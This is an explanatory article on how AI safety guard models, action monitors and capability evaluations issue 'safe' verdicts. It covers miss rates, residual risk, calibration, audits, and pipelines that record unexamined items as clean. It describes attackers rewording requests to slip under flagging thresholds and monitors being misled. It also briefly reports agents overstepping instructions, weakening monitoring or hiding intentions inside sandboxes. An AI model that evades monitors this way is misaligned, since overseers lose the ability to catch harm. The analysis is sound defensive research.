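# The hazards of an all-clear label in AI safety monitors and classifiers

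## What is an all-clear label, and where do AI safety systems give one?

Companies that offer AI models use automatic checks to scan what users type and what the model replies, monitor the commands a model runs on a computer, and test new models for dangerous skills before release. These checks sort what they examine into a few categories, and the lowest-risk category usually has a name such as "safe", "allowed" or "low risk". This label is an all-clear when nothing further happens to the items that receive it. Most items end up in this category, including the harmful ones that the check missed.

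NVIDIA's *Input Rails*, a tutorial for the company's NeMo Guardrails software, follows one message through such a check. An employee asks a company chatbot how many vacation days they get. Before the chatbot receives the question, the software sends it to a language model with ten rules (the message should not use abusive language, should not ask the bot to forget its rules, and so on) and a yes-or-no question about whether to block it. The model returns "No". The program stores the result as `$allowed` and uses it in only one instruction, which is to refuse and stop if the message is not allowed. There is no instruction for an allowed message, so the question goes on to the chatbot, which replies that full-time employees get 10 days. NVIDIA notes that this reply is wrong, but the check had worked properly, since it covered only whether the message broke one of the ten rules.

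In a filter of this kind, "safe" means both that no rule applies to the message and that the system may send it on. NVIDIA's prompt combines the two meanings, since its rules concern what the message contains while the question at the end asks what to do with it. Once the answer is in `$allowed`, only the permission remains. Yet whether a message breaks a rule doesn't always settle whether the system should send it on. A message may break none of the ten rules and still do harm in a way nobody thought to list. Another may look slightly suspicious and still deserve an answer, because the suspicion is too weak to justify the harm of refusing.

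An all-clear label is the lowest category in a label set (the complete list of answers that a check may give) when no further check or precaution follows it. In the purest case, nobody reviews or logs the item, and the program takes no extra care with it. Whether a label is an all-clear depends on what happens after it is given, not on its wording. A bare "No" is an all-clear in NVIDIA's tutorial. If the same program set aside one in every hundred passed messages for a person to read, that "No" would no longer be a full all-clear.

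### Guard models, action monitors and capability evaluations

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes one released in June 2026. It takes a user's prompt, along with any image or reply, and labels the prompt and the reply separately as "safe" or "unsafe". Given the prompt "How can I steal money from here?" and a reply that declines to help, it should label the prompt unsafe and the reply safe. The label also depends on the policy in use. NVIDIA's example is a question about dietary supplements for lowering cholesterol, which counts as unsafe under the default policy and safe under a custom policy that allows general health advice.

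Safety classifiers often give a reason when they label something "unsafe" but not when they label it "safe". Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the instructions for Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model, which must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of its output and list the violated categories on a second line only if the first line is "unsafe". Someone checking a "safe" verdict later would therefore have no explanation to examine, only the word itself.

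The programs around a guard model often discard still more information. To compare six guard models, *DARWIN* (2026), a study of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) and defences against them, had to reduce each model's output to safe or unsafe. For ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, the researchers took whichever word was more probable, "Yes" or "No", so a 51% "No" and a 99% "No" both counted as "safe". They skipped the explanation that YuFeng-XGuard can write for its verdict. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3Guard a third label, "controversial", but the rule in *DARWIN* lists only two. Commercial software does much the same. NVIDIA's reference page for these filters, *Content Safety*, describes a check that returns a single true-or-false value, with a list of violations from some models. If a guard model that reasons before answering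 reaches its output limit and returns nothing, the software typically treats the content as unsafe.

A monitor watches what an AI model reads, writes or does, and reports or stops what looks harmful. Monitors matter most for agents, models that run commands, edit files and use websites on someone's behalf. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must ask before acting outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setup in which a second AI agent reviews these requests instead of the user. The action runs if the reviewer approves it. If the reviewer denies it, Codex receives the reason and an instruction to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

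*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of this monitor's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. An action could therefore go ahead either because the reviewer approved it or, without review, under a rule that someone had set in advance for a whole class of actions. The sandbox is still a precaution, because it limits what those 9,280 actions can touch, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act within the sandbox in ways that the reviewer never sees.

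The remaining kind of system assesses a whole model. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack, and compares the result with a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels and reserves them for threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". In April 2026 the company added another threshold, the tracked capability level, in certain domains. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model's potential for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse against the tracked and critical levels separately. For each threshold, the label is either that the model has reached it or that it has not.

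A verdict that a model has "not reached" a critical capability level covers every later conversation with the model, so an error there would spread much further than a wrong verdict on one message. The verdict exempts the model from the strictest safeguards, but not necessarily from all of them. Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archive's summary of Google's own document, reports that the model had reached an alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the critical level, and that mitigations stayed active. OpenAI also ties safeguards to a capability level, which it calls "High", as its *GPT-5.5 Instant* shows.

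### The four outcomes of a yes/no test

A check that either flags or passes an item can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless item, which is a false alarm, or pass a harmful one, which is a miss. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested guard models and general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven existing test sets, and it gives an example of each error. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B passed a statement, containing no slur for a filter to catch, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

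The miss rate is the share of harmful items that a check labels safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Many papers call them the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Neither depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful. Residual risk is the probability that an item that the check labelled safe is harmful, and it depends on all three rates.

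Suppose that 10,000 requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1%, and that a filter misses 20% of the harmful requests and flags 10% of the harmless ones. These error rates are close to what Hu measured for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini (19.4% and 9.7%).

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "unsafe" | 80 (caught) | 990 (false alarms) | 1,070 |
| Labelled "safe" | 20 (misses) | 8,910 (correctly passed) | 8,930 |
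| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The filter misses 20 of the 100 harmful requests, so its miss rate is 20%. Those 20 make up about 0.22% of the 8,930 requests it labels "safe", and this smaller figure is the residual risk. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.8% of the messages its filter passes are harmless, even though the filter lets through a fifth of all harmful requests.

Overall accuracy helps even less. The filter in the table is right 89.9% of the time, while a program that labelled every request "safe" without reading it would be right 99% of the time. Hu made roughly half the test items harmful so that neither such a program nor one that flags everything would score well. Even on that test, anyone choosing a filter by accuracy would have picked OLMo-2-7B (68%) over Llama-3.1-8B (54%), although OLMo missed 54% of harmful items and Llama missed 8%. Llama's accuracy was lower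 because it flagged 85% of harmless items, compared with OLMo's 10%.

Dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms on Hu's items than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Part of ShieldGemma's miss rate can fairly be attributed to scope, since its policy covers only four types of harm and the test sets contain many more. That is little comfort to a user, though, because the label on an out-of-scope item is still "safe". A test set balanced by design can't show the base rate, so an operator has to estimate it from real traffic.

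### Why misses are harder to see than false alarms

Somebody usually notices a false alarm. When NVIDIA's filter blocks a message, the user reads "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that", and a user who asked an innocent question has good reason to complain. Codex keeps a list of up to ten recent denials in each thread, and the user can approve one for a single retry. OpenAI's documentation describes no similar list of approvals to reconsider. When a monitor wrongly approves something, the work continues. Any harm may come weeks later or affect someone else, and people may not connect it with a verdict that a program gave in half a second.

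The contrast has exceptions. A user will quickly notice a wrongly approved action that makes their files vanish, and some people who are wrongly refused just leave. Still, the operator has a count of refusals and can review them. In the OpenAI snapshot, one person could examine all seven denials in a morning. The snapshot has no figure for how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have stopped, and finding one would mean reviewing those actions again with a better method than the one that approved them.

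This difference also affects what developers measure. Trębacz and colleagues track friction in live use: how often Codex asks for approval, how often the reviewer refuses, how much delay it adds, and how often users overrule it. They measured misses mainly on synthetic cases, because ordinary traffic inside OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions. When the invented cases showed an agent overstepping its instructions (sending data where it should not, weakening security, doing something irreversible), the reviewer denied 90.3% and missed nearly 10%. They also have people and AI systems attack the reviewer, and some of those attacks misled it into approving commands. These methods are sensible, but they mean that the friction figures describe the real workload while the miss rate describes invented cases. Real examples are scarce at Anthropic too. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports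 testing the company's action monitor on 10,000 ordinary actions but only 52 real dangerous ones.

NVIDIA's page for Nemotron 3.5 is similarly lopsided, with a column for the false-alarm rate but none for the miss rate. To estimate the false-alarm rate, the company ran the model on three general test sets, assumed that every item was harmless, and counted each flag as an error. The rates were 3%, 6% and 0.1%. Readers can sometimes work out the miss rate from other figures. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with images, NVIDIA reports an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 score of 0.71 (F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct). If every item is harmful, an accuracy of 0.55 gives exactly that F1 score, and the model passed 45% of the items as safe.

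### The case for a category that lets work proceed

Some checks have to give an all-clear, because most items are harmless and nobody can review everything. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 actions left the sandbox, and each would have interrupted a person if the automatic reviewer hadn't reduced the interruptions to three. Interruptions also reduce safety by leading people to loosen the restrictions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had set Codex to allow every command that begins with the word "python", which covers nearly anything a program can do. Others switch the restrictions off altogether. OpenAI accepted that its automatic code reviewer would catch somewhat fewer real faults, reasoning that people bypass a slow or noisy defence.

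A filter that never let anything through unexamined would therefore not stay in use for long, so some category has to let work proceed. Designers still have to decide what that category should claim and what should follow from it. For example, an action approved in Codex runs at once, but the software keeps transcripts of the review sessions by default, so a user can check them later. NVIDIA's filter could likewise pass the vacation question under the label "breaks none of the ten rules", and the employee would get an answer just as quickly.

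## How likely is harm after a "safe" verdict?

Tests of guard models report a miss rate, but an operator deciding whether to rely on a "safe" verdict needs the residual risk, which is the probability that content labeled "safe" is harmful. The operator can use Bayes' rule to calculate this risk from the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate of harmful content.

### Working out the residual risk

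Write π for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Of all the items that arrive, a share πm is harmful and gets through, and a share (1 − π)(1 − f) is harmless and gets through. Residual risk is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

residual risk = πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f))

Suppose a guard model receives 100,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. It misses 46% of the harmful requests and flags 7% of the harmless ones. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) reports these average rates for Qwen3Guard-8B over 13 safety and security datasets.

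| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "unsafe" | 540 | 6,930 | 7,470 |
| Labelled "safe" | 460 | 92,070 | 92,530 |
| All | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 92,530 requests the guard labels "safe", 460 are harmful, so the residual risk is 0.5% and a "safe" verdict is right 99.5% of the time. But 99% of all requests were harmless before the guard read any of them, so the guard has only halved the risk, from 1% to 0.5%, and it has let through nearly half of the harmful requests.

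The guard's own contribution is easier to see in odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm). In that form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds of harm after "safe" = odds of harm before × m / (1 − f)

For this guard the multiplier is 0.46 / 0.93, or about 0.49, whatever the base rate. If 20% of the requests are harmful, as might happen among accounts with earlier violations, the guard misses 9,200 of the 20,000 harmful requests and passes 74,400 of the harmless ones. The residual risk is then 11% of "safe" verdicts, even though the guard's error rates have not changed.

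A multiplier of 1 means that the verdict carries no information. A program that flagged a random 90% of everything would miss only 10% of harmful items, but it would also pass only 10% of harmless ones, so its "safe" would be worthless. A low miss rate is therefore not enough. The error rates that Hu measured include a case of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Multiplier | Residual risk, 1% base rate | Residual risk, 20% base rate |
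|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% | 0.13 | 0.13% | 3.0% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% | 0.21 | 0.21% | 4.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% | 0.36 | 0.36% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 84.8% | 0.51 | 0.51% | 11.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% | 0.52 | 0.52% | 11.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.1% | 9.8% | 0.60 | 0.60% | 13.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B misses the fewest harmful items in the table, yet it flags so many harmless ones that its "safe" is worth about as much as ShieldGemma's, which misses half. In the 1% column every model's "safe" is right more than 99% of the time, and a buyer comparing 99.4% with 99.9% might think the choice hardly mattered, though OLMo passes five times as much harm as WildGuard. (WildGuard and Aegis trained on data that overlap with the test sets of the same names, so their rows may be somewhat too good.)

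### Test sets and real traffic

In Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, every general-purpose model either flags an item or doesn't. The dedicated guards answer in their own formats, and Hu scores them on six of the seven test sets, leaving out one about everyday moral judgments that they were never built to make. Half of the test items are harmful, but nobody should expect the same share in real traffic. An operator can easily correct for this by putting a different base rate into the formula, but that won't correct a miss rate measured on harmful items unlike those in the operator's own traffic.

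Miss rates vary widely across test sets. OLMo's 54% is an average over seven sets, ranging from 16% on XSTest to 94% on BeaverTails. XSTest contrasts dangerous questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous, while BeaverTails pairs prompts with replies across a broad range of harms. On BeaverTails, OLMo flagged about 6% of the harmful items and 7% of the harmless ones, so a "safe" verdict gave no information about whether an item was harmful. The layout of the question also affects the miss rate. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's miss rate on the moral-judgment set fell from 80% to 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%.

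The 46% and 7% in the running example need the same caution. They are averages in which a dataset of 400 items counts as much as one of 6,000, and several of the 13 datasets consist of prompt injections, which are commands hidden in material that a model reads. Faulkner and colleagues warn that benchmark results may be a poor guide to performance in production. The two figures are good enough for the example's arithmetic, but they don't predict what Qwen3Guard would miss on any particular service. Medical tests have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) notes that a test's error rates can change with the mix of lesions it examines, and that predictive values, the medical counterpart of residual risk, also depend on prevalence. Figures from patients already selected for surgery therefore don't carry over to a first examination.

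Estimates of the base rate on real traffic are scarcer than estimates of error rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a study of whether monitors can foresee an agent's misconduct from its early steps, cites a figure of roughly 8% malicious queries from earlier work on chat data. At that base rate, the guard in the running example would leave a residual risk of 4.1%. For coding agents, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the real sessions it examined. The 8% figure describes what users ask for, while the 1.9% figure describes what agents do, and *PreAct-Bench* notes that it uses the rate of malicious queries only as a stand-in for the rate of agent misconduct.

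*PreAct-Bench* uses its 8% rate of malicious queries to warn that flags can often be wrong. If a detector caught 90% of malicious queries and correctly passed 90% of benign ones, only 44% of its flags would be right, because benign queries are so much more common. Its "safe" verdicts would be right about 99% of the time. The rarity of malicious queries, rather than the detector's skill, makes the flags look unreliable and the "safe" verdicts look reliable.

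A single base rate for "harm" also hides differences between kinds of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the rate at which a model fails to refuse each kind of harmful request by how often that kind occurs in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The product corresponds to πm in the formula above, the share of all traffic that is harmful and gets through. A 1% failure rate on a common kind of request produces far more harm than the same rate on a rare kind. An operator can compute residual risk for each kind in the same way, which is useful because a 0.5% chance of help with a weapon is much more serious than a 0.5% chance of a rude message.

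### Confidence scores and calibration

Many guards can supply a probability along with the label. A 95% probability that an item is safe implies a 5% chance of harm only if the guard is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and average the gaps.

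A guard can have low calibration error and still be useless. If 10% of traffic is harmful, a program that labels everything "safe" with 90% confidence is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero, but it misses every harmful item.

OLMo is a partial example of this. Of the five models that Hu ranked, it had the lowest calibration error (0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1) but also the highest miss rate. When Hu computed the error separately for each class, it was 0.063 on harmless items and 0.310 on harmful ones, meaning that OLMo's confidence on harmful items was off by about 31 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, which flags nearly everything, showed the opposite pattern, with an error of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones.

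Any imperfect guard will look overconfident on the harmful items it misses, because those items are by definition its mistakes. An operator who sees a "safe" verdict also doesn't know which class the item belongs to, so splitting the error by verdict would be fairer than splitting it by class. Hu's error rates imply that on a balanced test about 37% of OLMo's "safe" answers were wrong, compared with about 18% of its flags. An average over both kinds of answer can't show an operator how far to trust the "safe" ones.

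Recalibration makes a model's probabilities more accurate but doesn't reduce the number of harmful items it misses. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the model's log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled examples, which pulls extreme probabilities towards 50%. The constants that Hu fitted ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, so all the general-purpose models had been overconfident. The method cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but changed none of their labels, so OLMo missed as many harmful items as before, though with lower confidence.

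A guard's probability also depends on an assumed base rate of unsafe texts, which is usually unstated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) state theirs in *Safety Reconstructed*. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It chooses the label that explains the words better. To turn this comparison into a probability, Lek and colleagues assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If such a guard gives a 10% probability of "unsafe", the odds are 1 to 9, and the operator has to multiply them by the odds of unsafe text in the real traffic. Even if the guard weighed the text perfectly, the true probability would be about 0.1% with a 1% base rate and about 2.7% with a 20% base rate.

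In held-out tests by Lek and colleagues, LLaDA-Guard had an average calibration error of 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard also gave substantially more wrong verdicts with over 90% confidence, a measure closer to what an operator fears. But that count combines harmful content missed with false alarms, and only the misses are relevant to a "safe" verdict.

Overconfidence also weakens a guard when an operator wants few false alarms. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) set two guards to flag just 1% of harmless items. LeanGuard, a small classifier, then caught 44.8% of harmful items, while GuardReasoner, a larger model that writes out its reasoning first, caught 10.1%. Na attributes the gap to GuardReasoner's probabilities, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so barely distinguish one doubtful item from another. At that setting, a "safe" verdict from GuardReasoner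 multiplies the odds of harm by 0.91, a reduction of only 9%.

### Auditing the cleared items

All these calculations require a miss rate, which an operator can't find by reviewing only flagged items. In the running example, reviewers who read all 7,470 flagged requests would learn that 540 were harmful. But they couldn't tell whether the guard had caught 540 out of 600 harmful requests, a miss rate of 10%, or 540 out of 5,400, a miss rate of 90%.

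Published enforcement totals don't show how many abusive accounts remain. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that a rise in a count like this may come from more abuse, more enforcement or a change of policy.

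In medicine this is called verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with a positive result get the definitive test, the study overestimates the share of ill patients the first test detects. Researchers often overlook this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

An operator can estimate the residual risk, the miss rate and the base rate by having reviewers check a random sample of the cleared items. Suppose they check 2,000 of the 92,530 requests labelled "safe" and find 10 harmful ones. The estimated residual risk is then 0.5%, which implies about 463 misses among all the cleared requests. Reviewers also confirmed 540 harmful requests among the flags, which brings the estimated total to 1,003. The estimated miss rate is therefore 463 / 1,003, or 46%, and the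 estimated base rate is 1%.

The scaling is essential because pooling the 10 audited misses directly with the 540 confirmed flags would give a miss rate of 1.8%. The sample also has to contain enough misses. With only 10, the 95% confidence interval around the scaled estimate runs from about 29% to 61%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reaches a similar conclusion about medical data. In its example, doctors had verified only 97 of the 6,745 patients with negative results, and statistical correction can't make up for so few known misses.

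Small audits that find nothing are easy to misread. If the true residual risk is 0.5%, a random sample of 100 cleared requests would contain no harmful ones about 61% of the time. Even 300 clean results show only, with 95% confidence, that the residual risk is below about 1%. The base rate in the running example is also about 1%, so such an audit would not rule out a guard that did nothing. To estimate a residual risk of 0.5% to within a fifth of its value, the operator would need to label roughly 19,000 cleared requests from a large stream.

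Wei and colleagues show how to reduce the labelling. A second classifier scores the cleared items and sorts them into bins, reviewers label a random sample from each bin, and the analyst weights each bin's result by the bin's size. Reviewers can then spend most of their time on bins that mix harmful and harmless items, since a few labels are enough to establish that a bin is nearly all harmless. If the second classifier is poor, the method saves less work but doesn't bias the estimate, because people supply the labels and every bin gets some. In their simulations, the best version saved up to half of the labelling.

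The test case is a filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords from a collection of 1.7 million, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but it found only 33% of the toxic comments. Of the comments it passed, 4.1% were toxic, which is less than a third below the original rate.

Even a low rate of reviewer error can greatly distort an audit's results. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless items harmful, a sample of 2,000 will contain about 20 false finds alongside the 10 real ones, and the estimated residual risk triples. Checking each find a second time takes little work because there are so few. Catching harmful items that the reviewers overlook is harder, and an audit can only count harmful items that a careful person would recognise.

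An audit also needs records to sample. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that switched off both a filter's blocking and its logging. To find out what had passed, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts, and it used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check the human side of the chats. Some operators can't inspect traffic at all, because their privacy terms forbid it.

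### Attackers and borderline items

Some harmful requests come from people who are trying to get a "safe" verdict, which the calculation so far has ignored. An attacker who is refused can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 46% chance of passing the guard, an attacker with three attempts would succeed 84% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since the guard may detect the same feature in all of them, but the attacker can learn from each refusal what to change. Retries also raise the base rate of harmful requests, because people whose innocent questions are answered have no reason to keep rewording them.

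Rewording moves harmful requests towards the line between the two labels. In an invented example, 4,000 of the 92,530 cleared requests score just short of a flag, and 300 of the 460 misses are among them. Residual risk in this borderline group is 7.5%, compared with under 0.2% in the rest. Attackers then reword 200 of the requests that the guard used to catch, so that they score just below the line. The borderline group now holds 500 harmful requests out of 4,200, which raises its residual risk to 11.9% even though the overall base rate is still 1% and the guard hasn't changed.

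*SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a way of estimating rare failures, describes the users of a deployed model as mostly benign with a small adversarial group, and considers how likely a violation is for a given adversarial share. Even when attackers are few, an average over all users gives little idea of the risk from their requests. Rewording may also weaken the guard as well as change the mix of requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that harm detection generally became less reliable on reworded requests. Attackers can also target the kinds of harm a filter often misses. Hu acknowledges that published error rates, such as OLMo's 72% miss rate on hostile statements about groups of people, could help someone find a filter that under-flags a particular harm.

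A miss rate measured before attackers have studied a guard may be too low a few weeks later, so the operator has to repeat the audit. Sampling extra items that score just below the flagging threshold, then weighting them back to their true share when estimating the miss rate, gives the best chance of noticing the change early. This extra sampling won't find attackers whose requests score as clearly harmless, so some of the sample still has to come from the items that look safest.

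## When does "safe" mean only that nothing was found?

An audit of cleared items can show how many harmful ones a filter let through, but not why. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a long contract, and the log records the guard model's verdict as "safe". The guard may have processed the contract and correctly found nothing wrong. It may have processed a harmful passage and classified it as acceptable. It may have run out of time, and the surrounding program entered "safe" by default. Or it may have checked properly for violence and hate speech, when the company was worried that the contract contained a customer's bank details. The log entry is the same in all four cases, but the last three need different fixes.

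| What happened to the item | What would correct a wrong "safe" |
|---|---|
| Examined and harmless | Nothing, since the label is right |
| Examined and misjudged | A better guard, or a lower threshold for flagging |
| Never examined | A repair to the program around the guard, then a new scan |
| Examined for a different question | A separate check that asks the right question |

Benchmarks mostly measure misjudgement, because every test item normally goes straight to the guard. In live use, the guard never reads some items, and a "safe" label on those items carries no information. If the guard in the running example timed out on a random 5% of requests, each unread request would keep its original 1% chance of being harmful, twice the residual risk of the requests that the guard read and passed. The average risk across all "safe" requests would rise only from 0.50% to 0.52%, so the operator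 would be unlikely to notice.

### Code that never reached the model

The clearest account of unexamined material comes from software security. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, studied 12 open-source tools that use language models to look for security flaws in code, including tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cisco and Visa. In these tools, ordinary code around the model chooses the files, splits them into functions, works out which functions an outsider could reach, interprets the model's replies and merges the findings into a report. Evron found 13 points at which these steps can lose a real flaw.

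A tool can miss a problem before the model runs, by wrongly leaving out a file or concluding that nothing in the program uses a certain function. It can also miss one afterwards. One tool stored its verdicts indefinitely without recording which version of the tool had produced them, so an old "clean" verdict could remain in place after an update that would have changed it. Two tools shipped with security checks that no standard scan ran.

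Much of the selection is deliberate, because sending everything to a model is expensive. In OpenAnt, one of two tools that Evron helps maintain, the steps before the model remove 96.4% of functions. If they wrongly remove a function, there is no second protection, and the report can still show no problems. The unreviewed actions of OpenAI's coding agent, by contrast, stay inside a sandbox.

Several tools also recorded their own failures as passes. Three required the model's reply to be in a fixed format and treated anything else as "no vulnerability". In one, a finding survived only if the reply began with "TRUE", so a reply that broke off early or opened with a polite sentence counted as a clean result. Some tools stopped at a maximum number of files or functions and dropped the rest. Evron also describes a test that can't run because its sandbox has no access to the database it needs, and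 the failed attempt is recorded as clean. The study did not trace this case to any particular tool.

A tool can omit material and still disclose the omission. Evron counts a loss as disclosed if the report, or another output file that the documentation points to, either names the missing item or gives a count of skipped items that a reader can connect with it. A console message doesn't qualify, because people reading the report never see it. A smaller total doesn't qualify either, because someone reading a report on seven files can't tell that there should have been eight. When Evron ran the file-selection steps of six tools on one specially built vulnerable file, all six kept its code from the model, and only one disclosed the omission.

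This is good evidence that such failures exist, but it doesn't show how common they are, because Evron chose the tools as illustrations and did not measure losses in real projects. Six of the 13 points each rest on a single tool. The six-tool test ran without the models, some of which can open files themselves and might have recovered the missing file. Maintainers have since fixed many of the problems. However common these failures are, a better model doesn't help with code it never receives or with a finding that a later step discards.

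### Keeping "not analysed" apart from "clean"

Evron's remedy is to record errors, timeouts and unreadable replies as "not analysed", a separate result from "clean". This adapts fail-safe defaults, one of the principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) for controlling who may use what on a shared computer. The principle is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that the system refuses everyone unless it finds a reason to let them in.

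Permission systems and exclusion systems behave alike while they work. A broken permission system tends to refuse somebody who is entitled to enter, and that person complains, whereas a broken exclusion system tends to admit somebody it should have refused, which nobody may notice in normal use. A filter's misses are harder to see than its false alarms for the same reason.

The same choice arises with a guard model that answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether to block a message. The program reading the answer can block only on a clear "yes", which lets the message through if the reply is garbled, or block on anything except a clear "no", which stops it. NVIDIA's software usually counts a reasoning guard's empty reply as "unsafe".

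That is safer than recording a pass, but it has costs of its own. An hour's outage would block every user, and the log would fill with "unsafe" labels that have nothing to do with what anyone wrote. With a separate result, the operator can retry the check, hold the message or let it through with extra logging, and can count the failures whichever course they choose. (The result also differs from abstention, where a system declines to judge an item and hands it on. Here the system may never have looked.)

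In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners that look for harmful code in the files used to store machine-learning models. They used 135 labelled specimens, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. One scanner, ModelScan, was right on all 67 specimens for which it reached a verdict, so it got a perfect score on the usual accuracy measures even though it reached no verdict on the other 68. Its coverage (the share of items it decided itself) was just under 50%.

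Of those 68 undecided specimens, 48 were malicious. Lan and colleagues recorded all 68 as "incomplete" and reserved "clean" for finished scans that found nothing. If they had recorded the incomplete scans as clean, ModelScan would have cleared 113 specimens, 48 of them malicious. Its residual risk would have been 42% and its miss rate 69%, even though none of its finished scans gave a wrong result. Treating every incomplete scan as a flag would have caught all 48 but raised false alarms on the other 20, which were harmless.

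Full coverage did not make a scanner better either. ModelAudit reached a verdict on all 135 specimens and caught every malicious one, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Lan and colleagues built all the specimens themselves, so the proportions would differ among real files.

### A correct answer to a different question

Even a completed and accurate scan can mislead a reader about what it covered. ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with programs, that an agent reads to carry out a task. Three scanners check each skill before publication. VirusTotal collects results from about seventy antivirus engines, a static analyser searches for dangerous patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses the risks of the actions the skill instructs an agent to take. A language model then weighs the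 results and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the scanners on 67,453 skills. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw and Rivera for NVIDIA, so the study isn't independent of the registry. For 81.9% of the flagged skills, only one scanner had raised a flag. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that ended up labelled suspicious but just 14 of the 206 labelled malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. The final labels are automatic and depend partly on the scanners, so the figures can't be used to determine which scanner is right. But they show that the scanners look for different things, and that the absence of a SkillSpector warning is poor evidence that a skill contains no malware.

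None of the three scanners checks whether a particular company would permit what a skill tells the agent to do. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, examined that question for 66,192 skill versions from the same registry. All three scanners and the language model had rated 29,257 of them clean. Of these, 705 tell the agent to do something that many operators forbid an agent to do unattended, and in 658 cases that is fetching code from the internet and running it. One of the two published security standards that Taneja and Weber cite calls for technical controls that let only authorised scripts run.

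The scanners had not necessarily made a mistake. A typical skill in this group contains an ordinary installation command from a real company. Taneja and Weber point out that the same command might be acceptable at a two-person startup and prohibited at a bank, and a registry can't determine at publication which of them will install the skill. The "clean" label concerns only malice, and no label in the set indicates whether an organization permits the command.

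The figure of 705 greatly overstates how widespread the problem is, because 506 of the skills come from one publisher that repeated the same installation line across its catalogue. The other 199 come from 134 publishers. Taneja and Weber also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They propose checking each action just before an agent takes it, and their company, Pheo, sells software that does this. They evaluated that software without testing a competitor's.

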